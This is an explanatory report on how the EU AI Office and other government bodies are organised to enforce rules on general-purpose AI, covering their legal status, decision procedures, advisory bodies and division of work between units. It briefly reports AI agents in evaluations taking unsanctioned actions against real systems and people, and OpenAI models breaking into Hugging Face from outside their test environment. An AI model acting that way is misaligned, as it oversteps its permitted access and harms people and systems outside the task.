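# How governments organise the bodies that enforce rules on general-purpose AI

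## What must a government body do to enforce rules on general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models are examples. Several governments now have laws that bind the companies behind such models, and each has had to decide which public bodies will apply them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the legal term to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. This section therefore starts with the Act's definitions.

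### Models, systems and providers

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into various other products. *General-purpose AI models*, an explainer from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts this with a specialised model that only spots faulty components on a production line.

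An AI system is the product or service that a company builds on one or more models. For example, ChatGPT is a system and GPT-5 is a model. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, normally count as systems too, because an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, as the European Commission explains. A provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Many companies are the provider of a system but not of the model inside it.

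Companies cannot directly measure a model's "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a figure based on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is counted in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. If training took more than 10^23 of these operations, and the model can generate text, speech, images or video, the Commission will generally treat it as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training). The figure is only an indication, because the rules may exclude a model above it that lacks generality and may cover a versatile model below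 it.

A stricter set of duties applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over an AI. The threshold here is 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher, and it has more legal weight because under *Article 51*, the Act's classification rule, the law presumes that a model above it has capabilities matching the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold.

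The number of models at each level of compute gives a rough idea of the workload. In July 2025 The Stack reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the lower level. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the upper threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi called that threshold outdated and reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, without getting a commitment. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, so the enforcement body has to track how capable models of a given size have become.

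### Why sector regulators fit the problem poorly

Governments mostly divide regulation by sector, with one authority for banks and another for medicines, for example. This worked fairly well for earlier AI. A credit-scoring model did one job, and the authority that knew lending law was well placed to judge it. Now a bank, a hospital and a school may all run products on the same general-purpose model, developed by another company, quite possibly abroad. Each regulator sees only the use in its own sector, so none has an obvious reason to ask the developer whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and many would lack the legal power to demand an answer.

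According to Schwab and colleagues, the difficulty is that a developer sets a model's capabilities in training, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single product reveals them all. For example, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear anywhere the model is available.

General-purpose models are also harder to test than models built for one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how evaluators test a single-task model. They hold back some cases with known outcomes, run the model on them, and count the errors. Evaluators know what to measure, the range of inputs is limited, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so evaluators use sets of questions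 meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. The results are often only loosely related to how the model performs in real use.

Wang and colleagues would prefer regulators to target the uses of AI and their effects rather than models. A model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and screens job applicants raises different concerns in each role, and a rule for the model as a whole has to ignore those differences. Such a rule can rely only on technical properties such as compute, which are easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm.

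The argument is convincing for hiring, lending and legal work, where sector law already exists and an authority can examine the actual decision. It is much weaker for weapons or cyberattacks, where there may be no regulated firm between the model and the person misusing it. Regulating only model developers also carries a risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that it could let "domain specialists", the firms that adapt models for particular markets, sell harmful applications unchecked. The AI Act has rules for both developers and these firms, so both sets of rules need an enforcer.

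### The tasks and the skills they need

A body that enforces rules on general-purpose AI must do two types of work. Compliance work means interpreting the rules, checking whether companies follow them, and building legal cases against those that do not. Lawyers and investigators can do most of it. Frontier-risk work means finding, testing and judging the severe risks of the most capable models, and it requires people who could plausibly get jobs at the companies they supervise.

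A government body must first write guidance, because companies cannot comply with a phrase like "significant generality" until they know how officials interpret it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, for example, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Writing such guidance takes a lawyer who can draft a usable rule and an engineer who can judge whether a threshold like "a third of the compute" is technically meaningful.

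Guidance also has to stand in for missing technical standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Companies can instead sign up to a code of practice that sets out detailed measures. A company that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and officials must assess those methods one company at a time.

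Collecting information is the most routine part of the job and probably the largest. Providers must keep technical documentation on a model's design, training, testing and energy use, and hand it over on request. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. People who work with providers can also report violations anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and firms that build on others' models have their own complaints channel. The enforcement body therefore needs investigators who know what to ask for, can spot what is missing from the answer, and can keep trade secrets safe.

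Testing a model is the clearest example of frontier-risk work. Evaluators need access to the model, computers to run it on, and the skill to draw out abilities that a casual user would never see. For some risks, they also need a biologist or a security specialist to judge whether the output would help an attacker. The tests can be hazardous too. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. An enforcement body that wants to run such tests therefore needs secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

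Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Someone at the AI Office has to read each report quickly, decide how bad the incident is, and know whom to call.

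A case from July 2026 shows why officials want a working channel. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

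After a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, the EU AI Act directs the responsible authority to respond, for example with a recall. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that for a model with systemic risk, the Commission can choose whether to step in, and the provider has to propose regulatory action. Officials without technical knowledge would have little basis for challenging the provider's proposal.

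For many duties, deciding whether a company has broken the rules is compliance work. Checking that a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data requires careful reading but no technical testing. Other decisions require technical judgement. If a provider claims that its model should not be classed as a systemic risk despite using more than 10^25 operations in training, the Commission needs evidence about what the model can do to accept or reject the claim. Evaluators have to produce results that lawyers can use, and the lawyers have to understand those results well enough to defend the decision in court.

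As the last step in enforcement, the AI Office can require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk, and it can impose a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Setting the amount takes lawyers and people who can read company accounts. Ordering a change to a model is harder, because officials must know which change would reduce the risk and check afterwards that it did.

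### Where governments put the work

No government has to give all these tasks to one body, and there are several kinds of body to choose from.

A unit inside a ministry or department is the simplest to create, since it can use the parent's staff, budget and legal powers. The AI Office, for example, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In such a unit, the people who enforce the rules work close to the people who write them, under the same political leadership.

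An independent agency has its own leadership and legal protection from day-to-day political instructions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is a small example. It also enforces the AI Act's rules on the AI systems those institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

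Some governments leave enforcement to a prosecutor or attorney general, who takes companies to court. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time). The law's threshold is 10^26 operations used in training, ten times the EU's upper threshold. This approach uses experienced litigators and avoids the need to build a new regulator, but the office will usually have to find technical experts elsewhere.

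An emergency or security body is suited to the urgent parts of enforcement. Under the same Californian law, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such an office is used to taking in urgent reports and alerting other agencies, but not to judging a developer's safety tests.

A testing institute evaluates models but cannot give companies orders or fine them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the UK's institute as a government-funded scientific authority of this sort. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no mandate to compel incident reports or enforce any rules about them.

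Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Four in five of the governance bodies they found had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on the results, so a worrying test result usually leads to action only if another authority takes it up.

Even a country with a strong central enforcer would need ways for its agencies to share information and act together, because AI products fall under several laws at once. Under the scoring scheme in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a country earns top marks for making such arrangements permanent, and also for having a dedicated body with operational independence and clear authority to investigate, fine and set standards. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under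 the microscope* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, so a similar case today could fall under both laws.

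## Where does the EU AI Office sit, and who takes its decisions?

The AI Office is a directorate inside DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. It has no legal identity separate from the Commission. Its staff investigate companies, test models and draft decisions, but the 27 commissioners, acting together as the College, have the power to adopt those decisions. The College can delegate some of this power to a single commissioner or to the head of a department.

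### The Office's legal status

The European Commission created the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect five months before the AI Act, the law the Office enforces. EU negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the Commission wanted to start preparing before its formal adoption.

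The decision placed the Office in DG CNECT's "administrative structure" and made it subject to the department's annual management plan. In this plan the Director-General, who heads the department, states the year's intended results and how to achieve them. The Office's goals are therefore set out in the same plan as the department's work on telecoms and online platforms. The Office must also follow the Commission's internal processes, so its drafts go through the same consultation and approval as those of any other directorate.

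The AI Act then kept the Office inside the Commission. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added articles that give "the AI Office" powers to inspect and fine companies, so in law those powers belong to the Commission.

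The Office has no legal personality, so it cannot sue, be sued or sign contracts in its own right. A company that wants to challenge one of the Office's decisions has to sue the Commission. The Commission's Legal Service would defend the case, because only it may represent the Commission in court.

The Office has no separate budget. Under the 2024 decision, its permanent officials come from DG CNECT's existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for its other staff and its operations. According to a footnote in the decision, the Office is not a "European Office" as defined in the EU's financial rules, a category that includes the Publications Office. Fines relating to AI systems go into the EU's general budget, so the Office does not profit from imposing them, although it can recover the costs of its work on systems that break the rules.

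The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a duty to give the Office "adequate resources". According to its preamble, these should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. However, the duty would be difficult to enforce because it specifies no figure and leaves the EU's normal budget procedure unchanged.

The Commission placed the Office in DG CNECT by its own decision, which it can revise. It could therefore probably move the Office to another department, or raise its rank, without asking the European Parliament or national governments. It could not transfer the power to enforce the rules on models to an outside agency in the same way, because the Act gives that power exclusively to the Commission.

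### From directorate to Office

On 29 May 2024, the Commission announced that Lucilla Sioli, its Director for AI and Digital Industry and an EU official since 1997, would lead the AI Office, according to Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. Her existing directorate became the Office on 16 June. The Commission planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them.

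In *EU AI Office* (2024), the campaign group CAIDP Europe called the new structure a "slight adaptation" of the existing directorate and criticised the secrecy of the process. The group also asked what part the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights, would play.

The criticism of the structure is accurate, but converting a directorate let the Office start writing guidance and hiring specialists two years before its enforcement powers began, with experienced officials already in place. The Office also kept work that has little to do with enforcement. By May 2026, its six units included one for robotics and one for health, alongside those for compliance and safety, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

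The Commission's departments are divided into directorates, and directorates into units. The Office is a directorate of DG CNECT, so its director ranks above the heads of its units and below the department's Director-General, who works under the commissioner responsible for digital policy. The Director-General allocates staff and money within the department. If the Office needs ten more engineers, its director has to persuade the Director-General to provide them or to seek them from the rest of the Commission.

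### Who can adopt a decision

The AI Act gives powers to "the Commission" without specifying who within it should use them. That depends on the Commission's rules of procedure, set out in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), which provide four ways to adopt an act.

| Procedure | Who decides | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | The College, at a meeting | Politically sensitive or important matters |
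| Written | The College, without a meeting; the draft passes at the deadline unless someone halts it | Matters that need no debate |
| Empowerment | One commissioner, who can usually pass the power to a Director-General | Routine and recurring management or administrative acts |
| Delegation | A Director-General, authorised directly by the College | Routine and recurring management or administrative acts |

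Officials can do much of the work without any of these procedures, including meeting companies, reading technical documentation, analysing test results and drafting decisions. The Commission needs a formal procedure to adopt a legal act, such as an order that binds a company.

The College would almost certainly have to adopt any decision to fine a major AI company or keep a model off the market, because it would be hard to describe either as routine. The AI Office would draft the decision and send it to the Legal Service and other interested departments for their opinions. The responsible commissioner would have to agree to it. If the commissioners were going to consider the draft at a meeting, their chiefs of staff would discuss it first, at their weekly meeting under the Secretary-General, the Commission's most senior official. The commissioners would then adopt it, with at least 14 of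 the 27 in favour if it came to a vote.

This gives people outside DG CNECT several chances to object. Under the written procedure, a single commissioner can have a draft suspended by giving reasons. For instance, a commissioner worried about trade relations with the United States could hold up a fine on an American company and ask for a discussion. A negative opinion from the Legal Service normally stops a written procedure from starting, but the commissioners can still adopt the draft at a meeting.

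The College can also act quickly. Commissioners normally have at least five working days to consider a written draft, but the President can allow fewer than three when the matter is urgent. This could matter if the Commission had to restrict a dangerous model before finishing its investigation.

Formal requests for information are better suited to delegation. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026 and will presumably send many more. If the College has classed them as routine, a commissioner or the Director-General could adopt them. Whoever holds the power must first consider whether a request is politically sensitive enough to go to the College. The College can also instruct that person or take the decision itself.

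A decision demanding access to a model is harder to classify, and the College might reasonably treat it as routine in one case and not in another. Much of its content is technical, since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to specify the tools, conditions and deadline for access. But it can also require a company to give access to its source code and its model's weights (the learned parameters), which are often its most valuable secret.

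How the Commission has divided these decisions in practice is not publicly known. The Commission keeps its registers of empowerments and delegations on its intranet, and it does not appear to have published any that covers the AI Act. The rules show who may adopt a request for information, but not whether the College, the commissioner or the Director-General actually does so.

A Director-General can pass delegated powers further down, including to the AI Office's director, only for certain decisions on selecting projects and awarding grants and contracts. The director may therefore be able to approve a research grant, but cannot receive delegated power to fine a company or order it to change a model.

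All the commissioners share responsibility for what the College adopts, so the signature on a decision doesn't reliably show who made it. When the College adopts a decision addressed to a particular company, the responsible commissioner counts as the signatory. The European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024) names Henna Virkkunen as an Executive Vice-President, and she took on the digital portfolio that December. General rules carry the President's name, so Ursula von der Leyen signed the July 2026 regulation on access to models. The President also influences the whole process, because she sets the agenda for meetings, can move portfolios between commissioners and can require a commissioner to resign.

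### The bodies that advise the Office

The AI Act set up the AI Board, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum to advise on how to apply it. None of them can order the Commission to open a case, impose a fine or drop an investigation.

The AI Board represents the EU's national governments. Each member state appoints one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The AI Office attends meetings without a vote, prepares the agenda and provides the secretariat. The Board helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. It can also issue opinions on its own initiative, including on how the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but the Commission does not have to follow these opinions.

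Ireland chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026 because it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. At that meeting, the Board endorsed rules under which it will elect its chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The rules apply from the next meeting, which the Commission expects in early March. Since a Council presidency lasts six months, an elected chair should have more time to follow the Office's work, though the change gives the Board no new powers.

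A single national authority has somewhat more leverage than the Board. If it suspects that an AI system under the Office's supervision breaks the Act, it can send the Office a reasoned request to look into it. The Office must reply within four months and give its reasons if it decides not to act.

The Commission selects the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel. They must be independent of AI providers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. They advise the Office on how to test models and which ones to classify as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint Panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, without the open call it would normally hold to find outside experts.

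The Panel's most important power is to send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter systemic-risk rules. The Panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. After informing the Board, the Commission may then request information or evaluate the model.

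The Commission does not have to investigate when the Panel issues an alert. The Panel cannot demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to request them. Ignoring an alert would still be awkward for the Commission, because the Board can give an opinion on it, so national governments would probably learn that experts chosen by the Commission had warned about a model.

The Commission appoints stakeholders from industry, start-ups, civil society and universities to the Advisory Forum, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and its three main standards bodies have permanent seats. The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but it writes opinions only when the Commission or the Board asks for them.

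The Advisory Forum also started late, first meeting on 19 June 2026, about six weeks before the AI Office's enforcement powers over models began. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs, from the digital rights group CDT Europe and the Portuguese data company Starkdata. The European Commission reports in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* that the Office asked for the Forum's views on AI companions and AI agents.

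Unlike these advisers, a separate Artificial Intelligence Committee of national officials votes on the detailed rules that the Commission adopts to apply the Act, such as the July 2026 regulation on access to models. Under the EU's general procedure for such rules, the Commission normally cannot adopt a draft that the committee votes against. National governments can therefore block a rule about how the Commission imposes fines, but the committee does not vote on individual fines.

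### Who can overturn a decision

A company that objects to a binding decision can take the Commission to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its lower court, the General Court, normally hears such cases first. For most decisions, the judges check whether the Commission acted lawfully and annul the decision if it did not. They have more freedom over fines, which the Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase, whether the Commission fined the provider of a model or of an AI system.

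National courts have a much smaller role. When the AI Office wants to inspect a company's premises in an AI-system case, national law may require a judge's permission. The judge can refuse if the inspection would be arbitrary or excessive, and can ask the Office to explain its suspicions. But the judge cannot demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision was lawful.

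A company preparing its defence can see much of the evidence against it, but the July 2026 regulation excludes the internal documents of the Commission's advisers (the Board, the Panel and the Forum) from the company's right of access to the file. The Commission can still disclose information from those documents that it needs to prove an infringement.

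## How do the AI Office's compliance and safety units divide the work?

Two of the AI Office's six units enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Regulation and Compliance unit interprets the AI Act, advises on procedure and administers sanctions. The AI Safety unit tests models and assesses their risks. It also monitors whether companies follow the rules and prepares many of the formal steps in an investigation. The two units' work therefore overlaps, and the Commission forms teams of lawyers and technical staff for individual cases.

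### The six units and their heads

The Office started with five units, which EUbusiness listed in *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By May 2026 the European Commission listed six:

- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- Excellence in AI and Robotics, which funds research and development
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, which encourages companies and public bodies to use AI
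- AI for Societal Good, which runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling
- AI in Health and Life Science

The health unit is the only addition. The Commission counted five units in a May 2025 vacancy notice and six in a December 2025 notice, so it probably created the health unit between those dates. Its July 2026 job notices still use the same names for the compliance and safety units.

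Four of the six units mainly promote or apply AI and have no obvious part in a case against a model provider. The innovation unit, for example, manages a network of hubs that help businesses adopt AI and coordinates the department's work on foreign investment, according to a European Commission notice from late 2025. The office also has two advisers outside the units, one for science and one for international affairs.

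By June 2024, four of the five original units had a head but the safety unit did not, as Agence Europe reported in *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). Kilian Gross, previously in charge of AI policy at DG CNECT, took over the compliance unit. Cécile Huet led robotics, Martin Bailey societal good, and Małgorzata Nikowska innovation.

### What each unit does

General-purpose models are only part of the compliance unit's work. According to the European Commission's December 2025 notice, the unit prepares guidance and detailed rules for the whole AI Act, runs the AI Board's secretariat and keeps track of the national authorities. It also manages the rules on banned practices and reviews the list of high-risk uses. In enforcement, it "contributes to investigations and possible infringements" and administers sanctions. It coordinates the Office's staff and money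 with the director, which probably gives it some influence over the safety unit's resources.

The safety unit has a narrower subject, but it does more enforcement than its name suggests. In 2024 the European Commission described its work as identifying systemic risks, finding ways to reduce them, and developing tests. By August 2025, according to a Commission notice, the unit was also working directly with leading providers on compliance, preparing decisions to request documents and information, and investigating possible violations. It responds to alerts about systemic risks and works closely with the Scientific Panel.

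The table shows which unit handles each task. "Stated" means the Commission has described the task as the unit's job. "Inferred" means the unit's other duties make it the likely choice.

| Task | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organising the drafting of the code of practice | Compliance unit | Stated |
| Monitoring whether companies follow the code | Safety unit | Stated |
| Reading companies' safety frameworks | Mainly the safety unit | Inferred |
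| Commissioning outside tests | Safety unit | Inferred |
| Preparing decisions that demand information | Safety unit | Stated |
| Receiving reports of serious incidents | Probably the safety unit | Inferred |
| Giving legal advice on procedure | Compliance unit | Stated |
| Drafting findings against a company | Probably a team from both units | Inferred |
| Administering sanctions | Compliance unit | Stated |

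The entry on incident reports is the least certain. The safety unit already handles alerts about dangerous models, and its staff could best judge how serious an incident is. But the compliance unit coordinates the Office's "databases and reporting", which might include a register of incidents.

The Commission also recruits for the two units together. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), published in July, invited technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals to apply for posts starting in 2027. It did not reserve any profession for one unit, so a lawyer could join the safety unit and a technologist could join the compliance unit. Technologists and lawyers would investigate possible infringements in "multidisciplinary case teams". A separate notice for a legal officer in the compliance unit (European Commission, 2026) describes the same kind of team.

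### The code of practice as a source of work

The compliance unit organised the drafting of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and published the code that July. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third only for providers of models with systemic risk.

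A company can sign some chapters without the others. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the Office had to check xAI's transparency and copyright practices by other means.

The copyright chapter belongs most clearly to the compliance unit. The chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions not to collect their content and handling complaints from rights holders. The unit develops the Office's approach to copyright with Directorate I, the part of DG CNECT responsible for media policy. Judging a copyright policy is mostly legal work, although an engineer may have to check whether a company's web crawler obeys websites' instructions.

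Responsibility for the transparency chapter is less clear, but the two units probably share it. Under this chapter, companies record how they built a model, what data they used and how much energy training took. Checking that every field is filled in is routine compliance work. However, the safety unit leads the design of model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's abilities and limits, and its engineers are better able to tell whether a technical description is plausible.

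Most of the safety unit's routine work under the code comes from the safety and security chapter. A company that signs the code must write a safety and security framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks across its models. It must also write a report on each model the chapter covers, so every major release gives the unit something new to read. The company must also tell the Office about serious incidents and update its documents when circumstances change.

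Even this chapter includes legal and organisational questions. For example, Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026 the European Commission's DG CNECT published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would with a statute, and then compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It produces a detailed checklist for companies, which officials in either unit could also use.

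### How a safety framework passes through both units

The Commission does not appear to have published its procedure for handling a framework, but much of that procedure is fairly clear from its job notices and contracts.

A company's framework might include a promise not to release any model that gives a beginner "substantial help" in making a biological weapon. The code requires the company to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

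Operations staff probably register the framework first. Under the July 2026 job call, operations specialists sort incoming communications, track exchanges with each company, and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. They could therefore notice that a framework was late or lacked a required part before anyone assessed the science.

The safety unit then probably does the main review, because it monitors compliance with the code. A biosecurity specialist would ask whether "substantial help" is a sensible limit and whether the company's tests could detect a model that exceeds it. A security specialist might read the part on protecting the model from theft.

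These specialists can draw on outside work. The European Commission's tender *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* sought contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models. It was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six parts each cover one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
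- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

For each type of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and what level of capability is concerning. They also build evaluation tools that only the Commission may use, according to the copy of the tender on AuftragSelect, a German procurement site. Secrecy matters because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the consortium for the first type of risk and will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The safety unit could then compare the company's idea of "substantial help" with an independent one.

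This comparison addresses a problem that Martino Lena (2026) raises in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Companies partly define for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test, and when to stop testing. Martino Lena argues that they do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This slightly understates what the code requires, because companies that sign must justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. But they still choose the criteria, and two companies could make the same promise about "substantial help" while using tests of very different difficulty. A lawyer can check whether a company kept its promise as the company defined it, but judging the definition requires scientific expertise.

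The compliance unit's lawyers probably read the framework next, or at least those parts where the safety unit has doubts. One such part might be the section on Commitment 8, in which the company has to allocate four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages risk
- managing the risks themselves
- supporting and monitoring that work
- providing assurance that it is adequate

If the company has given all four to the same executive, nobody independent is checking the work. The lawyers then have to decide whether this breaks the law. Because the code is voluntary, falling short of one of its measures is not automatically an infringement. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so someone has to link the weakness in the framework to a specific duty in the Act.

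If the Office needs more information, the safety unit prepares the request. It presumably had a large part in the first formal requests of August 2026. Mätzler notes that these were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The compliance unit's lawyers probably checked them too, since their job includes advising on procedure.

If the company's answers are unconvincing, the safety unit might test the model or have a contractor test it. A case team would then use the results to draft a finding. The safety unit's specialists would probably write the part on what the model can do, and lawyers the part on why this breaches the Act. The draft would go to the rest of the Commission for approval.

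### The missing head of AI safety

The safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. On 13 June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, would get the job. Four days later, Agence Europe described the post as vacant and said an announcement was unlikely before the summer. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025) that the Commission had chosen Delescluse.

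Before the safety unit had a permanent head, the Commission finished the code of practice and put the safety tender out to bid, and the Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025. The compliance unit had a head from the start and was organising work on the code. Its lawyers may therefore have had more influence over the division of labour than they would have had with a strong counterpart in the safety unit, though there is no direct evidence of this.

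The lead scientific adviser's post took even longer to fill. The Commission advertised it in November 2024. The adviser would lead the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focus on testing "in close collaboration" with the safety unit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The post was still empty when Delescluse got his job. Alessandro Abate now holds it. The University of Oxford announced his appointment in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* around the time enforcement began. He is an Oxford professor who studies verification, the use of mathematical methods to check that a system behaves as intended.

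Critics including the think tank CFG had wanted scientists in both posts. CFG made the case in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*, written when both had been empty for more than 100 days. CFG pointed out that the American AI Safety Institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety within a similar time. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the hiring problems on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent different member states.

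The Commission's adviser is a scientist, while the unit's head, Delescluse, is a digital policy specialist. Delescluse's two decades in the field should help in getting decisions through the Commission. Most of the unit's more than 40 staff have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, so it doesn't rely on its head for technical knowledge. But the head usually decides what a unit works on first, and an adviser outside it can only recommend that it run a particular test.

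### Is it better to separate technical and legal work?

The main argument for a separate safety unit is that it protects technical judgement. If evaluators find that a model is less dangerous than the lawyers expected, and they work for the person running the case, they may feel pressure to keep testing until they find something worse. Evaluators with their own manager can report an inconvenient result more easily. A specialist unit can also set its own standards for good testing, and it probably appeals more to scientists as a place to work.

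Separation might also encourage companies to be candid, because an engineer at an AI company may discuss a model's weaknesses more openly with another engineer than with a lawyer who could use them in a case. But the AI Office's safety unit both works with companies on compliance and investigates them, and the Commission's descriptions of the unit mention no barrier between these roles. Companies therefore have little reason to expect that what they tell the unit will stay out of a case file.

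The argument for joint teams is that they would produce better evidence. If a model gives dangerous instructions in three out of fifty attempts, a court would want details such as which version of the model the evaluators used, whether the normal safeguards were on, and whether someone else could repeat the result. If the evaluators did not record these details, the company could argue that the finding is unreliable. A lawyer involved from the beginning would tell them what to record.

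The Commission's private tests make early cooperation even more important. When a company defends itself, the evidence it can see may include the questions from a private test, which would make the test much less useful for the company's future models. The team therefore needs to decide in advance which tests it is willing to reveal. It might use one set of questions for routine monitoring and keep another for formal cases.

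Joint case teams drawn from separate units are a reasonable compromise. Specialists keep their own manager and colleagues but work with lawyers when a case requires it. The arrangement is weakest when the team writes a single document, because lawyers may want to leave out doubts that a scientist considers essential. The commissioners who decide the case might then never hear about those doubts. The Office could reduce this risk by keeping the evaluators' signed report, including its uncertainties, as a separate document in the case file.

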